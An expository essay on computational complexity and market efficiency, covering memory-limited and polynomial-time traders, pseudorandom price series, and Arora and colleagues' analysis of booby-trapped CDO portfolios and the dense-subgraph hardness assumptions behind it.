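One extra day of memory can let a trader profit reliably where no profit was possible before. Suppose two coin tosses decide whether the price rises or falls on days 1 and 2, and the price rises on day 3 if the first two days went the same way and falls otherwise. Yesterday's return alone does not help predict today's, but the first two days together determine the third. The market is therefore efficient with respect to memory-1 strategies but not memory-2 strategies. For every m, a longer version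 of this pattern gives a market that is efficient with respect to memory-m strategies but not memory-(m + 1) strategies.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues also prove that traders with short memories can create profits for traders with longer ones. For memories of two and three days, their construction is a 13-day pattern in two halves. Each half contains a move of size 30 and, three days later, a move of size 1. Coin tosses decide the direction of the moves on most other days, and some of those moves have distinctive sizes, so traders can work out roughly where they are in the pattern.

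The direction of the large move follows from the two days before it in the first half and from the three days before it in the second. The direction of each small move follows from the three days before it in both halves, but the rule reverses in the second half.

A trader with a two-day memory can predict only the first large move, for a gain of 1. With a three-day memory, she can predict both large moves, for a gain of 2. She cannot predict the small ones, because she cannot work out from the last three days which half she is in.

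If the trader with the shorter memory goes first, her correct prediction shrinks the first large move from 30 to 29 and leaves the second at 30. A trader with a three-day memory can then tell the halves apart and predict all four moves, for a gain of 4. If another trader with a three-day memory goes first instead, both large moves shrink to 29, the halves still look alike, and the gain stays at 2.

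The gain doubles only because the model counts correct predictions and not money. In money, the trader with the longer memory could make 60 per pass through the original pattern and 61 after the other trader had acted, since the two extra predictions concern moves of size 1. (Larger final moves would make the difference bigger.)

The result also depends on people trading one after another. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that some popular strategies change only once a month, which gives faster traders time to exploit their effects. They suggest using the model to understand the technological arms race between quantitative trading firms. The model shows that such an advantage is possible, but it can't show how often the advantage occurs because it uses a pattern designed for a proof.

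### A price series that only an unbounded trader can predict

Anyone who remembered a few more days could exploit the patterns above, but a cryptographic pseudorandom generator can hide a pattern from every polynomial-time trader, even one who remembers the whole past. The generator is a fast algorithm that turns a short random seed into a much longer series of bits that is computationally indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. Suppose a share price rises by $1 when the next bit is 1 and falls by $1 when it is 0. Everyone knows the algorithm, but the seed is a secret 128-bit string.

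A trader with unlimited computing power can list all 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, cross out those that disagree with the prices so far, and bet each day on the outcome that most of the remaining seeds predict. Whenever she is wrong, at least half of the remaining seeds drop out, so she makes at most 128 mistakes however long the series runs. With a good generator, about half of the wrong seeds drop out every day, whether or not she is wrong. After 150 days she has almost certainly found the right seed and can predict every later outcome.

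Nobody could carry this out, because a computer that tested 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need around ten trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) of them.

No polynomial-time strategy can consistently predict the generator's series correctly on 51% of days. If one existed, we could use it to test whether a series came from the generator. On 100,000 fair coin tosses, the strategy would be right about 50% of the time and would almost never reach 51% by luck, so a score near 51% would indicate that the series came from the generator. But by definition, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the generator's output from fair coin tosses. The same argument rules out any edge that is more than negligible.

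Strictly speaking, "polynomial time" has no meaning for a seed of fixed length, since even 2¹²⁸ steps is a constant. In the theorems, the seed's length therefore grows, and a bounded trader's edge shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that length.

This market is weak-form efficient with respect to polynomial-time traders but not with respect to an unbounded one. An economist could not discover the pattern either, because the prices would pass every feasible statistical test of randomness. Yet the prices contain very little information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the output of a secure generator has a short description that also runs quickly. The trader's difficulty is finding that description. Each day's price is a trapdoor question, one whose author (here, whoever chose the seed) knows the answer from having built it.

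### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

If P = NP, a bounded trader can find the seed. The question "Is there a seed starting with 0 that produces the prices so far?" is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed seed by running the generator. She finds the first bit this way, then the second given the first, and has a full 128-bit seed after 128 questions. Once the price history is comfortably longer than the seed, the seed she finds is almost certainly the right one. So pseudorandom price series can exist only if P ≠ NP.

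It is not known whether the converse holds. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, as Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues note in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024). A computer can evaluate a one-way function quickly but cannot feasibly reverse it except on a negligible share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since there is no publicly known way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes quickly.

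But the generator has to be hard to predict for nearly every seed, and P ≠ NP is not known to guarantee this. Researchers do not know whether even average-case hardness would be enough for secure cryptography (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*).

Suppose that P ≠ NP but one-way functions do not exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates a theorem that Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990. Without one-way functions, a fast algorithm given the output of any fast random process could pick a seed almost uniformly at random from those that could have produced it. The restated version guarantees this only for infinitely many input lengths. A trader who knew the process could run it forward from many such seeds and see how often the price rose next. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*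 (2024) also proves that, without one-way functions, the next bits of nearly all the output of any such process become predictable.

Bounded traders would then forecast these series about as well as unbounded ones, even though the market would still be inefficient by Maymin's theorem. When a fast process generates the prices, the gap between bounded and unbounded traders therefore depends on whether one-way functions exist, and not directly on whether P equals NP.

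Nandakumar and colleagues study gamblers who bet on each bit of an endless series and pay a fee on their whole wealth every time. If one-way functions exist, there are series on which a gambler with unlimited computing power gets rich despite a fee of 49% per bet, while no polynomial-time gambler gets rich even if the fee is only 1%. They also prove a partial converse. If a fast process with a short seed almost always produces series on which efficient gamblers do much worse than one would expect from the seed's length, then there exist functions that are one-way for infinitely many input lengths. They leave open whether P ≠ NP has a similar equivalent in betting terms.

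### Stronger machines and the order book

Weinberger classifies traders by the kind of machine they use. The weakest is a finite-state machine, whose memory has a fixed size however long the data. A short program can write out the whole series 123456789101112…, but a finite-state machine cannot get rich by betting on its digits, because every block of digits appears as often as it would in a random series.

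A pushdown automaton also has a stack, a memory where it can access only the top item. Weinberger constructs a series that defeats every gambler of this type. He lists the gamblers and picks each symbol to minimize their combined wealth, giving less weight to those further down the list. The proof needs no unproved assumption, because the program that writes the series can compute more than any gambler it defeats. The same method defeats all polynomial-time gamblers if the program may take longer than polynomial time. One-way functions matter when the series must also take little computation to produce, as market prices presumably do.

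He measures what a trader gets from data by its "pragmatic information", which is how much a message changes her probabilities of acting one way or another. In his example, a price mostly alternates between $5 and $6. A trader who would otherwise toss a coin learns to buy after a fall and sell after a rise with 95% probability, so yesterday's price change gives her 0.72 bits. Her trades narrow the range to $5.10–$5.90, and a second trader with the same rule gets 0.59 bits. As more people copy the rule, the information in the price change keeps falling.

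By Weinberger's theorem, determining whether an order will ever go through is PSPACE-complete. The theorem concerns predictors far stronger than traders with limited memory or time. If orders could be of any size, no algorithm could always settle the question. The proof assumes a fixed list of conditional orders that the forecaster can read in full, with no news and no unexpected traders.

Under these assumptions, the forecaster can copy the list and run it. The problem is hard because the run can be very long. For example, a hundred securities, each with either no units or one unit on sale, can act as the digits of a binary counter, so that one last order goes through only after about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. But the exchange has to process those steps too, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion orders a second. If an order will go through within the next million steps, the forecaster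 can find out in roughly a million steps. The theorem therefore does not show that anything due to happen this week is hard to predict for someone who can see all the orders.

Real traders have a different problem, because they must choose their orders without knowing what others will do. Weinberger adds two practical difficulties that his proof does not cover: a complete description of the market would include the order books of every security, and news may change the market before anyone finishes the calculation.

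His own experience suggests that ordinary speed matters too. When he joined the bank HSBC in 1992, one trader worked full time finding triangular arbitrages, in which exchanging money through a third currency gives a better rate than exchanging it directly. Checking for one takes a couple of multiplications. Some months later the bank had to reassign the trader because its systems were too slow to catch the opportunities regularly. Much faster systems still catch them sometimes.

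## Hiding bad assets in a portfolio of derivatives

Someone who sells complicated securities may want to create a trapdoor question. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, show how a bank could do this with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities paid from a pool of loans. The bank knows which of its loans are bad and can distribute them among the pools so that buyers lose money, even though every buyer can see exactly what is in every pool.

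### Lemons, pooling and tranching

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described how hidden defects can stop trade. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, 20% of used cars are worthless "lemons", and only the sellers know which. A buyer will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars who want more leave the market, and once only lemons remain, nobody buys. Trade can continue if the owners of good cars value them at least $200 less than buyers do, perhaps because they are moving across the country and need cash. This $200 is the lemon cost. Sellers can also reassure buyers with repair records or a warranty.

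Another solution is to sell many cars together. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a hypothetical seller with 100 cars who offers the right to use up to 80 of them. About 80 of the 100 will work, so a buyer can pay nearly $80,000 without knowing which ones.

Peter DeMarzo analysed a financial version of this idea in 2005. Arora and colleagues illustrate it in a magazine version of their paper (2011) with a bank that holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults. The bank knows the default rate, but buyers know only that it is between 10% and 15%. The pool is worth $90 million at a 10% default rate and $85 million at 15%.

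The bank splits the pool's income into two tranches. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million and the junior tranche receives the rest, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is less than 0.1% at the lower default rate and about 7% at the higher one. The magazine version gives roughly 0.1% for the higher rate, which appears to be an error. The senior tranche's expected payoff differs by only about $150,000 between the two rates, compared with $5 million for the whole pool. The bank can therefore sell the senior tranche for nearly its full value and keep the junior tranche, whose value depends more on the bank's private knowledge.

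Buyers can also learn about the mortgages from what the bank keeps. If the bank knows that the default rate is 15%, it can sell the whole pool for $85 million, a fair price. If the rate is 10%, selling at that price would lose it $5 million, so it keeps the junior tranche, and buyers can infer that the mortgages are good. DeMarzo proved that a single tranched CDO is the best security for the seller in his model, and that the lemon cost goes to zero on average as the number of assets grows.

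### A contract that only its author can price

The buyers in DeMarzo's model lack some of the seller's information, but they can work out everything that follows from the information they have. Arora and colleagues describe a contract for which no real buyer could do this. The contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to the nearest whole percent, is the last digit of one of that number's factors.

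The seller creates the number by multiplying two large primes. In a small example, 7,019 × 5,683 = 39,888,977, and the contract pays if unemployment is 3% or 9%, matching the last digits of the primes. A buyer who sees only the product can tell from its last digit that the primes end in either 3 and 9 or 1 and 7, but not which. If everybody expects unemployment of 3%, the contract is either almost certain to pay or almost worthless. An ordinary computer can factor an eight-digit number immediately, but as far as is publicly known, it cannot factor a suitable 1,000-digit number. A price halfway between the two values would be efficient relative to every bounded buyer, but not relative to the seller.

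Arora and colleagues accept that this "factoring derivative" is nothing like the products that banks sell. They use it to introduce their main claim, that a seller can hide similar knowledge in a set of ordinary-looking CDOs.

### A bank with a thousand pools

DeMarzo's seller puts all the assets in one pool and chooses only where to divide it into tranches. A large bank sells many CDOs, so it also chooses which loans go into which pool. The hardness result depends on this extra choice. Arora wrote in a comment on *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* (2009), a post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, that the intractability arises only with high-volume sellers.

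In the model, a bank has N classes of assets, such as mortgages to borrowers in one state with similar credit scores. It divides the assets into M pools of D assets each, with no two assets in a pool from the same class. In a good class, each asset defaults with probability 1/2, independently of the others. In a lemon class, every asset defaults. Buyers know that there are between 0 and 2n lemon classes, with every number equally likely, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons. All sales are public, and buyers can see the class of every asset in every pool.

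Take N = 4,000, M = 1,000 and D = 100, so each class has 25 assets. Let n = 100, and suppose the bank has the maximum of 200 lemon classes. An asset that does not default pays $40,000.

The simplest product in the paper is a binary CDO, which pays a fixed $1.4 million if at most 65 of the 100 assets in its pool default, and nothing otherwise. The payment equals the income from 35 assets, so the bank can always make it from the pool, and it keeps any income left over. If 66 or more assets default, the CDO fails and the bank keeps all the income from the remaining assets. The bank therefore gains when a CDO fails if the buyer paid a price based on a lower chance of failure.

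### Why about √D lemons are enough

If a pool has no lemons, 50 of its 100 assets default on average, with a standard deviation of √100/2 = 5. The limit of 65 is three standard deviations above the average, so the CDO rarely fails. A lemon always defaults, rather than half the time, so each one raises the expected number of defaults by 0.5.

| Lemons in the pool | Expected defaults | Chance that the CDO fails |
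|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 52.5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 55 | 1% |
| 20 | 60 | 11% |
| 30 | 65 | 45% |
| 40 | 70 | 88% |

Bad assets, or lemons, make up 5% of the bank's assets, so placing them at random puts about five in each pool and does little harm. A pool with 20 lemons is nearly thirty times as likely to fail as one with five.

The number of lemons needed grows only with the square root of the pool's size. In a pool of 10,000 assets, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is 50, and a limit three standard deviations above the average is 5,150 defaults. Raising the expected number of defaults to that limit takes 300 lemons, which is 3% of the pool, whereas a pool of 100 needs 30%. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which voters toss coins. Among a million such voters, the margin is typically around a thousand votes, so a bloc of about a thousand can often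 decide the result.

The bank therefore does best to concentrate its lemons in some of the pools. Suppose it puts 30 lemons into each of 50 pools and spreads the rest evenly. The other 950 pools now have slightly fewer than four lemons each, so they are a little safer than before. About 26 of the 1,000 CDOs will fail, including about 23 of the 50 tampered ones, compared with only about four if the lemons were placed randomly. Arora and colleagues call the tampered subset a booby trap.

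### Looking for the booby trap

Pools and asset classes can be represented as dots in a graph, with a line joining each pool to every class it contains. An honest bank connects each pool to D classes at random. A dishonest bank chooses m pools and connects each to d of the lemon classes and to D − d classes at random. It also adjusts the other pools so that no class appears suspiciously often overall. A buyer would have to look for the resulting planted dense subgraph, a set of pools and a set of classes with more lines between them than chance would produce.

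A buyer with unlimited computing power can always find the booby trap. She can go through every set of 200 classes and check whether any 50 pools contain too many assets from it. In an honest portfolio, a given set of 50 pools has about 250 lines to a given set of 200 classes, compared to 1,500 in the booby trap. The probability that chance would produce 1,500 is less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, and there are fewer than 10⁴³⁰ ways to choose the pools and classes, so an honest portfolio will almost certainly contain nothing like the booby trap. If the buyer finds no dense subgraph, she knows that the bank has not concentrated its lemons, even though she can't tell which classes they are.

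But there are more than 10³⁴⁰ sets of 200 classes, so no real buyer could check them all. She would need a shortcut, and Arora and colleagues assume that none exists because, for suitable sizes, honest and booby-trapped portfolios are computationally indistinguishable. This assumption concerns average-case hardness and is stronger than P ≠ NP. Princeton CITP's early summary, *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, attributes the difficulty to the NP-completeness of finding dense subgraphs, but Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the paper, explains in a comment there that the result needs the stronger assumption.

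An honest bank can't prove its innocence. Pointing to a dense subgraph proves that a portfolio contains one, but there is no known short proof that a large random portfolio doesn't. The bank therefore has no equivalent of the car dealer's repair records. It could reveal which classes are lemons, but it would then have to convince buyers that its list was complete.

### Lemon cost and the cost of complexity

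Arora and colleagues measure the damage by comparing two expected payoffs. Let F be what a set of products pays. Its lemon cost is

Δ = E(F | no lemons) − min E(F | 2n lemon classes)

where the minimum is over all the choices of which 2n classes are the lemons. We take the minimum because the bank arranges the pools to suit itself. As with the used cars, Δ is how much a seller without lemons would have to prefer cash before she would accept a price based on the worst case.

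Write R for the distribution of honest portfolios and P for a distribution of booby-trapped ones. The cost of complexity is

max [E_P(Δ) − E_R(Δ)]

where the maximum is over every P that is computationally indistinguishable from R. In other words, it is the largest increase in lemon cost that a seller can hide from polynomial-time buyers. For a buyer with unlimited computing power it is essentially zero, because she can recognize any booby trap that matters.

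The paper gives these lemon costs, leaving out constant factors and smaller terms:

| Product | Honest pools | Booby trap |
|---|---|---|
| No derivatives | n | n |
| Binary CDO | n · N/(M√D) | n · √(N/M) |
| Tranched CDO | n · N/(MD) | n · √(N/(MD)) |
| Binary CDO-squared | close to 0 | N/4 |
| Tranched CDO-squared | close to 0 | n · √(N/(MD)) |

For the bank with 4,000 classes and 1,000 pools of 100 assets, the lemon cost is n without derivatives. With binary CDOs, it is about 0.4n if the pools are honest and 2n if they contain a booby trap. On these figures, binary CDOs more than halve the lemon problem if buyers have unlimited computing power, and double it if they do not.

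The 2n comes from the largest booby trap the seller can expect to hide. Arora and colleagues put this at about n√(M/N) pools, which is 50 here. Each CDO pays an amount proportional to N/M, which is 4 here, and 50 × 4 = 200 = 2n.

The constants make a large difference at this size. In the units of the table, each CDO pays 1.4, not 4, and fewer than half of those with 30 lemons fail. With one unit equal to $1 million, a direct calculation gives a lemon cost of about $5 million with honest pools and $35 million with the booby trap. Selling the assets without derivatives has a lemon cost of $100 million. Even if all 50 tampered CDOs failed, the cost would be about $70 million, so the buyers in this example are still better off with derivatives.

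The booby trap multiplies the cost by seven, but it would make derivatives worse than having no derivatives only if the bank used larger pools and more than eight asset classes per CDO. Arora and colleagues write that most of their asymptotic effects are already significant "at magnitude of thousands". That may be true of the gap between honest and tampered pools, but their claim that derivatives can amplify the lemon problem holds only at larger numbers.

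#### Tranched CDOs

Most actual CDOs pay less as defaults rise, rather than all or nothing. In a tranched CDO, the senior tranche of each pool still pays $1.4 million if at most 65 assets default, but it loses only $40,000 for each default beyond that. With 30 lemons in its pool, it loses about $67,000 on average, or 5% of its maximum payoff, compared with 45% for a binary CDO with the same pool.

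Concentrating the lemons moves losses from the junior tranches, which the seller keeps, to the senior tranches, which the buyer holds. The seller can therefore profit from cheating, although many people in finance expected that keeping the junior tranches, which take the first losses, would deter it. Suppose two pools would have 60 defaults each, all absorbed by the junior tranches. If the seller moves lemons between the pools so that they have 45 and 75 defaults, the total is the same, but the buyer's senior tranche in the second pool loses the income from ten assets, and the seller gains the same amount.

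By the formulas in the table, the lemon cost for tranched CDOs is 0.04n with honest pools and 0.2n with a booby trap. Both stay below n however large the portfolio is, because one default can cost the buyers of tranched CDOs at most one asset's income. For ordinary CDOs, hidden tampering therefore takes away part of the benefit that DeMarzo found, but this does not show that buyers would be better off without CDOs.

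#### CDOs made of CDOs

A CDO-squared is a CDO whose pool consists of other CDOs. This second layer can turn a modest increase in the number of CDOs that fail into a near-certain failure of the CDO-squared. In the example, about four of the 1,000 binary CDOs fail if the bank is honest and about 26 if it has set the booby trap. A binary CDO-squared that pays nothing if 15 or more of them fail will therefore fail less than 0.1% of the time with honest pools and more than 99% of the time with the booby trap. When the threshold is halfway between the two expected numbers of failures, the buyer of a booby-trapped CDO-squared almost always loses the entire payoff, which is N/4 in the paper.

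For this theorem, Arora and colleagues let the pool size D grow as N^0.3, where N is the number of asset classes, and put 6√D lemons in each tampered pool. A pool can hold that many only if D is at least 36, which requires more than 150,000 asset classes. So their proof for CDO-squareds applies to portfolios much larger than the one in the example.

"Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" suggests using lemon costs to rank derivatives by complexity. Traders already regard a CDO-squared as more complex than a CDO, but counting layers is a poor measure because it would rank shares in an investment bank that owns CDO-squareds among the most complex securities.

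### Proving it after the losses

Once the loans have paid or defaulted, buyers in the simple model have enough information to expose the bank. All 25 assets in a lemon class default, whereas the chance of this in a good class is about one in 34 million. Buyers can therefore identify the lemon classes, look up which pools contained them and find the booby trap.

Arora and colleagues change the model so that this no longer works. Each class now has its own default rate, drawn at random from between 20% and 80% for good classes and between 50% and 80% for lemons. Lemons still default more often on average (65% against 50%), so the booby trap is still profitable. But half of the good classes also have rates above 50%, and nothing in their results distinguishes them from lemons. In a portfolio with 200 lemon classes and 3,800 good ones, around 1,900 good classes would look as bad as the lemons.

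A buyer could also start looking for the booby trap among the failed CDOs, since it contained 23 of the 26 that failed in the example. To prevent this, the seller has to set the limit on defaults low enough that a fixed share of honest CDOs also fail, and avoid putting too many lemons in any one pool.

The evidence that tampering can stay hidden after the losses is weaker than the evidence that buyers cannot detect it beforehand. Arora and colleagues have not proved that it stays hidden under their main assumption. They prove a result for a slightly different kind of random portfolio, where buyers may be able to tell that something is wrong but cannot find the booby trap. This proof needs a separate assumption, that the booby trap is hard to find even before the outcomes are known. Their talk *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives* nevertheless calls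 the consequence for "lemon laws" devastating, because a cheated buyer could not prove her case in court.

A reader of Lipton's post asks whether all the buyers together could prove that the bank had swindled them, since their combined losses would be too large to be bad luck. In the simple model they could, because an honest bank would expect about four failures and would practically never have 26. But the buyers would need to know the default rates. A real bank could reply that mortgages in general had done worse than anyone expected, and the buyers would have to find the booby trap to refute it. For the same reason, Arora and colleagues expect their theory to be difficult to test on historical data.

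They also consider a contract that fines the seller if anyone later finds a dense subgraph. Sellers must satisfy many constraints when they build a portfolio, so they might create a dense subgraph without knowing it. A buyer who found it could then wait to see how the loans performed and claim the fine only if she had lost money.

### Why a lower price does not solve the problem

An economist might object that buyers who know about booby traps will pay less. Arora and colleagues' 2009 draft gives an example in which half the sellers have lemons. If the product is worth V without lemons and V − Δ with them, buyers pay V − Δ/2 and break even on average. The commentary *Complex Financial Products* describes two alternatives, in which buyers are either fooled or know not to trust sellers.

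The 2012 paper replies that wary buyers impose the cost on sellers with few lemons, who cannot show that their products are better than the worst case. To measure this cost, Arora and colleagues return to DeMarzo's model. The seller wants cash, and values a dollar of future income at only 90 cents. She can signal that her assets are good by keeping a share of what she offers, because keeping a share costs her more if buyers are willing to pay more than it is worth. In equilibrium, the share she sells is

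(f / f₀)⁻¹⁰

where f is the product's expected payoff given what she knows, and f₀ is the lowest expected payoff that buyers think possible. If f is only slightly above f₀, she can sell nearly everything. If buyers fear something much worse than the truth, she has to keep most of it.

In the paper's example, a seller has lemons in 10% of her asset classes, and buyers think the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The losses below are percentages of the portfolio's value without lemons, and the shares sold are calculated from the formula.

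| What she offers | Share sold | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| One tranched CDO | 100% | 1% |
| Many binary CDOs, buyers with unlimited computing power | 88% | 2.34% |
| The assets themselves | 31% | 6.23% |
| Many binary CDOs, bounded buyers | 6% | 8.54% |
| Nothing | 0% | 9% |

When buyers are computationally bounded, the seller does almost as badly as if she could not sell at all. Most of the trade that would have benefited both sides does not happen, although nobody is cheated.

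The exact numbers matter less than the argument. Arora and colleagues chose the range of payoffs for the bounded case (60% to 80% of the lemon-free value) as an illustration and did not derive it from a particular portfolio. They also used the top of that range for f, although this seller has half the maximum number of lemons. If f is halfway up the range, her loss falls to 7.5%, which is still worse than selling the assets directly. The calculation also assumes that she keeps the same share of every CDO. Arora and colleagues believe this is her best strategy but have not proved it.

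#### Reputation

Another objection is that banks would lose customers by cheating them. In their talk, Arora and colleagues accept that reputation can solve any lemon problem, including this one, and say they show only what happens without it. They also quote Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders.

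A better answer is that tampering may be impossible to prove afterwards. Reputation works well for used cars because a lemon soon breaks down and the buyer knows whom to blame. If a booby-trapped CDO looks like one that wasn't tampered with but did badly, customers can punish a bank only for poor results, so they will also punish honest banks that were unlucky.

The magazine version mentions a 2010 case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with the short-seller Paulson to choose particularly bad mortgages for a derivative called Abacus, whose buyers lost almost $1 billion within months. But the buyers did not know how Goldman had selected the mortgages, so this was ordinary concealment, and the case doesn't show whether they could have detected the selection by computation.

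#### Are the products realistic?

The finance professor Jayanth Varma, in *Computational and sociological analyses of financial modeling*, thinks that a rational market would never create or trade such "weird binary CDOs". This is a serious objection to the paper's largest numbers, since every lemon cost above n comes from a binary product.

Arora and colleagues respond that tranched products can behave like binary ones in practice, because a small loss on a supposedly safe security may lead to a lower credit rating, a collapse in its price and lawsuits. They think this is especially true of credit default swaps, which insure the buyer against losses on debt. If tranched products do behave this way, the true costs would lie between the binary and tranched rows of the table, but Arora and colleagues do not estimate where.

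Some readers doubted that the computation was infeasible for the CDOs that banks actually sell. Keith Irwin, commenting on the Princeton CITP post, pointed out that the paper does not calculate how long checking a real portfolio would take, and that an approximate answer might be good enough for a buyer. Barak replied that nobody in the market was trying the best known algorithms. Rating agencies used Monte Carlo simulation, which averages random outcomes drawn from a model of the loans and would miss a booby trap.

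Arora conceded on Lipton's blog that for moderate sizes "there are probably ways to get around the intractability". He added that the market was so opaque that buyers might not be able to find out which assets were in which pools. Without that information, they could not search for a dense subgraph, however fast their computers were. *Financial instruments could be spiked with unfindable risks* (Schultz, 2009) quotes his broader warning that "even if you have the right model it's not easy to price derivatives".

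## How secure the hiding is, and derivatives built to prevent it

The derivatives result of Arora and colleagues depends on the densest subgraph assumption, which nobody has proved. As before, there are N asset classes and M pools of D assets, and the bank puts d lemons from 2n lemon classes into each of m tampered pools. The assumption is that no polynomial-time test can tell such a portfolio from an honest one with any constant advantage over guessing, provided that the sizes meet these conditions:

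| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MD is much larger than N | Each class appears in many pools |
| (md²/n)² is much smaller than MD²/N | The tampered pools do not have too many classes in common |
| For some δ > 0, n is at least N^(0.5+δ) and m is at least M^(0.5+δ) | The booby trap is not too small |
| d is at most about √D | The tampered pools have only about as many lemons as they need |

### A booby trap that a laptop could find

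The second condition guards against a simple test, which is to count four-cycles in the graph. A four-cycle is a loop of four lines, formed when two pools share two asset classes. Tampered pools share many lemon classes, so a booby trap creates extra four-cycles. The condition keeps the number of extra four-cycles low enough to look like random variation.

The bank in the earlier example (N = 4,000, M = 1,000, D = 100, n = 100, with 30 lemons in each of 50 pools) doesn't meet this condition. The left side is 202,500 and the right side is 2,500. By a direct calculation, an honest portfolio of this size has about 1.4 million four-cycles, with a standard deviation of about 1,200, and the booby trap adds roughly 7,000. A buyer could count the four-cycles on a laptop in seconds and compare the total with simulated honest portfolios.

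The mistake comes from ignoring constant factors. Arora and colleagues' formula for the largest booby trap a bank can hide, n√(M/N) pools, balances the two sides if each tampered pool has √D = 10 lemons. Using 30 lemons makes the left side 3⁴ = 81 times larger. For the sides to balance again, the bank could tamper with only five or six pools, which would make the lemon cost about $8 million, compared with $35 million for the full booby trap and $5 million for honest pools.

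The sizes in their theorem about CDO-squareds have a similar problem, since both sides of the condition grow as N^0.4. A slightly smaller booby trap, with N^0.68 tampered pools instead of N^0.7, would fix this without affecting the rest of the proof.

A better algorithm would lower the lemon cost in the same way, by limiting how many pools the bank could safely tamper with. For binary CDOs, the extra cost is proportional to that number, so a test that exposed booby traps half as large would halve the extra cost. By the paper's formulas, binary CDOs are worse than no derivatives only if the bank can hide more than about nM/N tampered pools.

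### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

Finding the densest subgraph of a given size is NP-hard in the worst case, but a bank's portfolio is mostly random, which may make the search easier. Buyers also don't need an exact answer, because in a large enough portfolio the booby trap is many times denser than anything in an honest one, and a rough approximation would expose it. No one has proved that P ≠ NP rules out computing such an approximation quickly. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026), in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, still have to assume that no fast algorithm gets within a constant factor of the densest subgraph of a given size.

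Complexity theorists cannot currently prove that a problem with random inputs is hard, as Dhawan, Mao and Wein (2023) note in *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials*. They can sometimes show that one random problem is at least as hard as another by converting instances of the second into instances of the first, but the converted instances must have the right distribution. This is difficult to achieve even for closely related problems. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, point out that nobody knows how to reduce the task of showing that random 4-SAT formulas have no solution to the same task for random 3-SAT.

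Arguments that hidden dense subgraphs are hard to find usually start from the planted clique problem, which is to find a large clique hidden in a random graph. Most researchers presume this problem is hard. But the existing reductions from it work only if the planted part and the rest of the graph have densities of the same order. Dhawan and colleagues explain that these reductions do not cover the sparser graphs where the best algorithms are more subtle.

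### The best known algorithms

The algorithms that Arora and colleagues had in mind come from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010). The paper defines a graph's log-density as the logarithm of its average number of lines per dot, divided by the logarithm of its number of dots. Its method detects a planted subgraph whenever the subgraph's log-density is higher than the surrounding graph's.

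Suppose a graph has a million dots, each with lines to about 1,000 others, so its log-density is 1/2. In a random group of 1,000 dots, each has about one line to another member of the group. A planted group of this size has log-density 1/2 if each member has about √1,000, or 32, lines to other members. The method works if the average is above 32, though it takes longer the closer the average is to 32. No known polynomial-time algorithm detects a group just below this threshold, even though the group can be about 30 times denser than chance would make it.

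The method counts small patterns. For example, no three dots in a random graph with log-density below 2/3 share more than a few neighbours, but a subgraph with log-density above 2/3 contains three dots that share many. Other thresholds require larger patterns.

Bhaskara and colleagues also give algorithms that work slightly below the threshold in "mildly exponential" time, and they mention the derivatives result as a reason to study such algorithms. Their main method does not carry over directly to graphs of pools and asset classes, but Arora and colleagues still keep the booby trap's log-density below the portfolio's to be safe.

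Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson based a public-key encryption scheme on a similar assumption, that hidden dense subgraphs are hard to find. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. The scheme gives codebreakers a reason to look for better algorithms for finding these subgraphs. However, it is limited evidence for the derivatives result, because it uses smaller planted subgraphs and also needs a second assumption.

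### Evidence from low-degree tests

Another kind of evidence is a proof that a whole family of tests fails. A low-degree test assigns 1 to each possible line that is present and 0 to each that is absent, then combines these numbers by adding and multiplying. Counting four-cycles is a test of degree four, because checking whether each four-cycle is present means multiplying four of these numbers. Such a test is useful if its average result on booby-trapped graphs differs from its average on honest ones by much more than its normal variation.

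Dhawan and colleagues proved that, in a graph of n dots, low-degree tests for planted groups of fewer than √n dots start to work at exactly the log-density threshold. Below it, tests fail even if their degree grows with n, as long as the degree grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. For larger groups, the best low-degree test is to count all the lines. A bank could defeat that test by keeping the total constant, as it does when every pool has D assets. The theorem concerns ordinary graphs, so it supports the assumption about pools and asset classes only by analogy.

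Dhawan and colleagues also describe a result that matters to an honest bank trying to prove its innocence. Sum-of-squares, a powerful family of optimization methods, cannot certify that a random graph has no dense subgraph below the same threshold. But certifying this can be harder than detecting a booby trap, so the result does not show that buyers would fail to detect one.

Limits on low-degree tests may also apply to other algorithms. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey, reports that the low-degree thresholds for planted dense subgraphs match those of the best known algorithms. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured, much more generally, that if low-degree tests fail on a sufficiently symmetric problem with some random noise, every polynomial-time test fails too.

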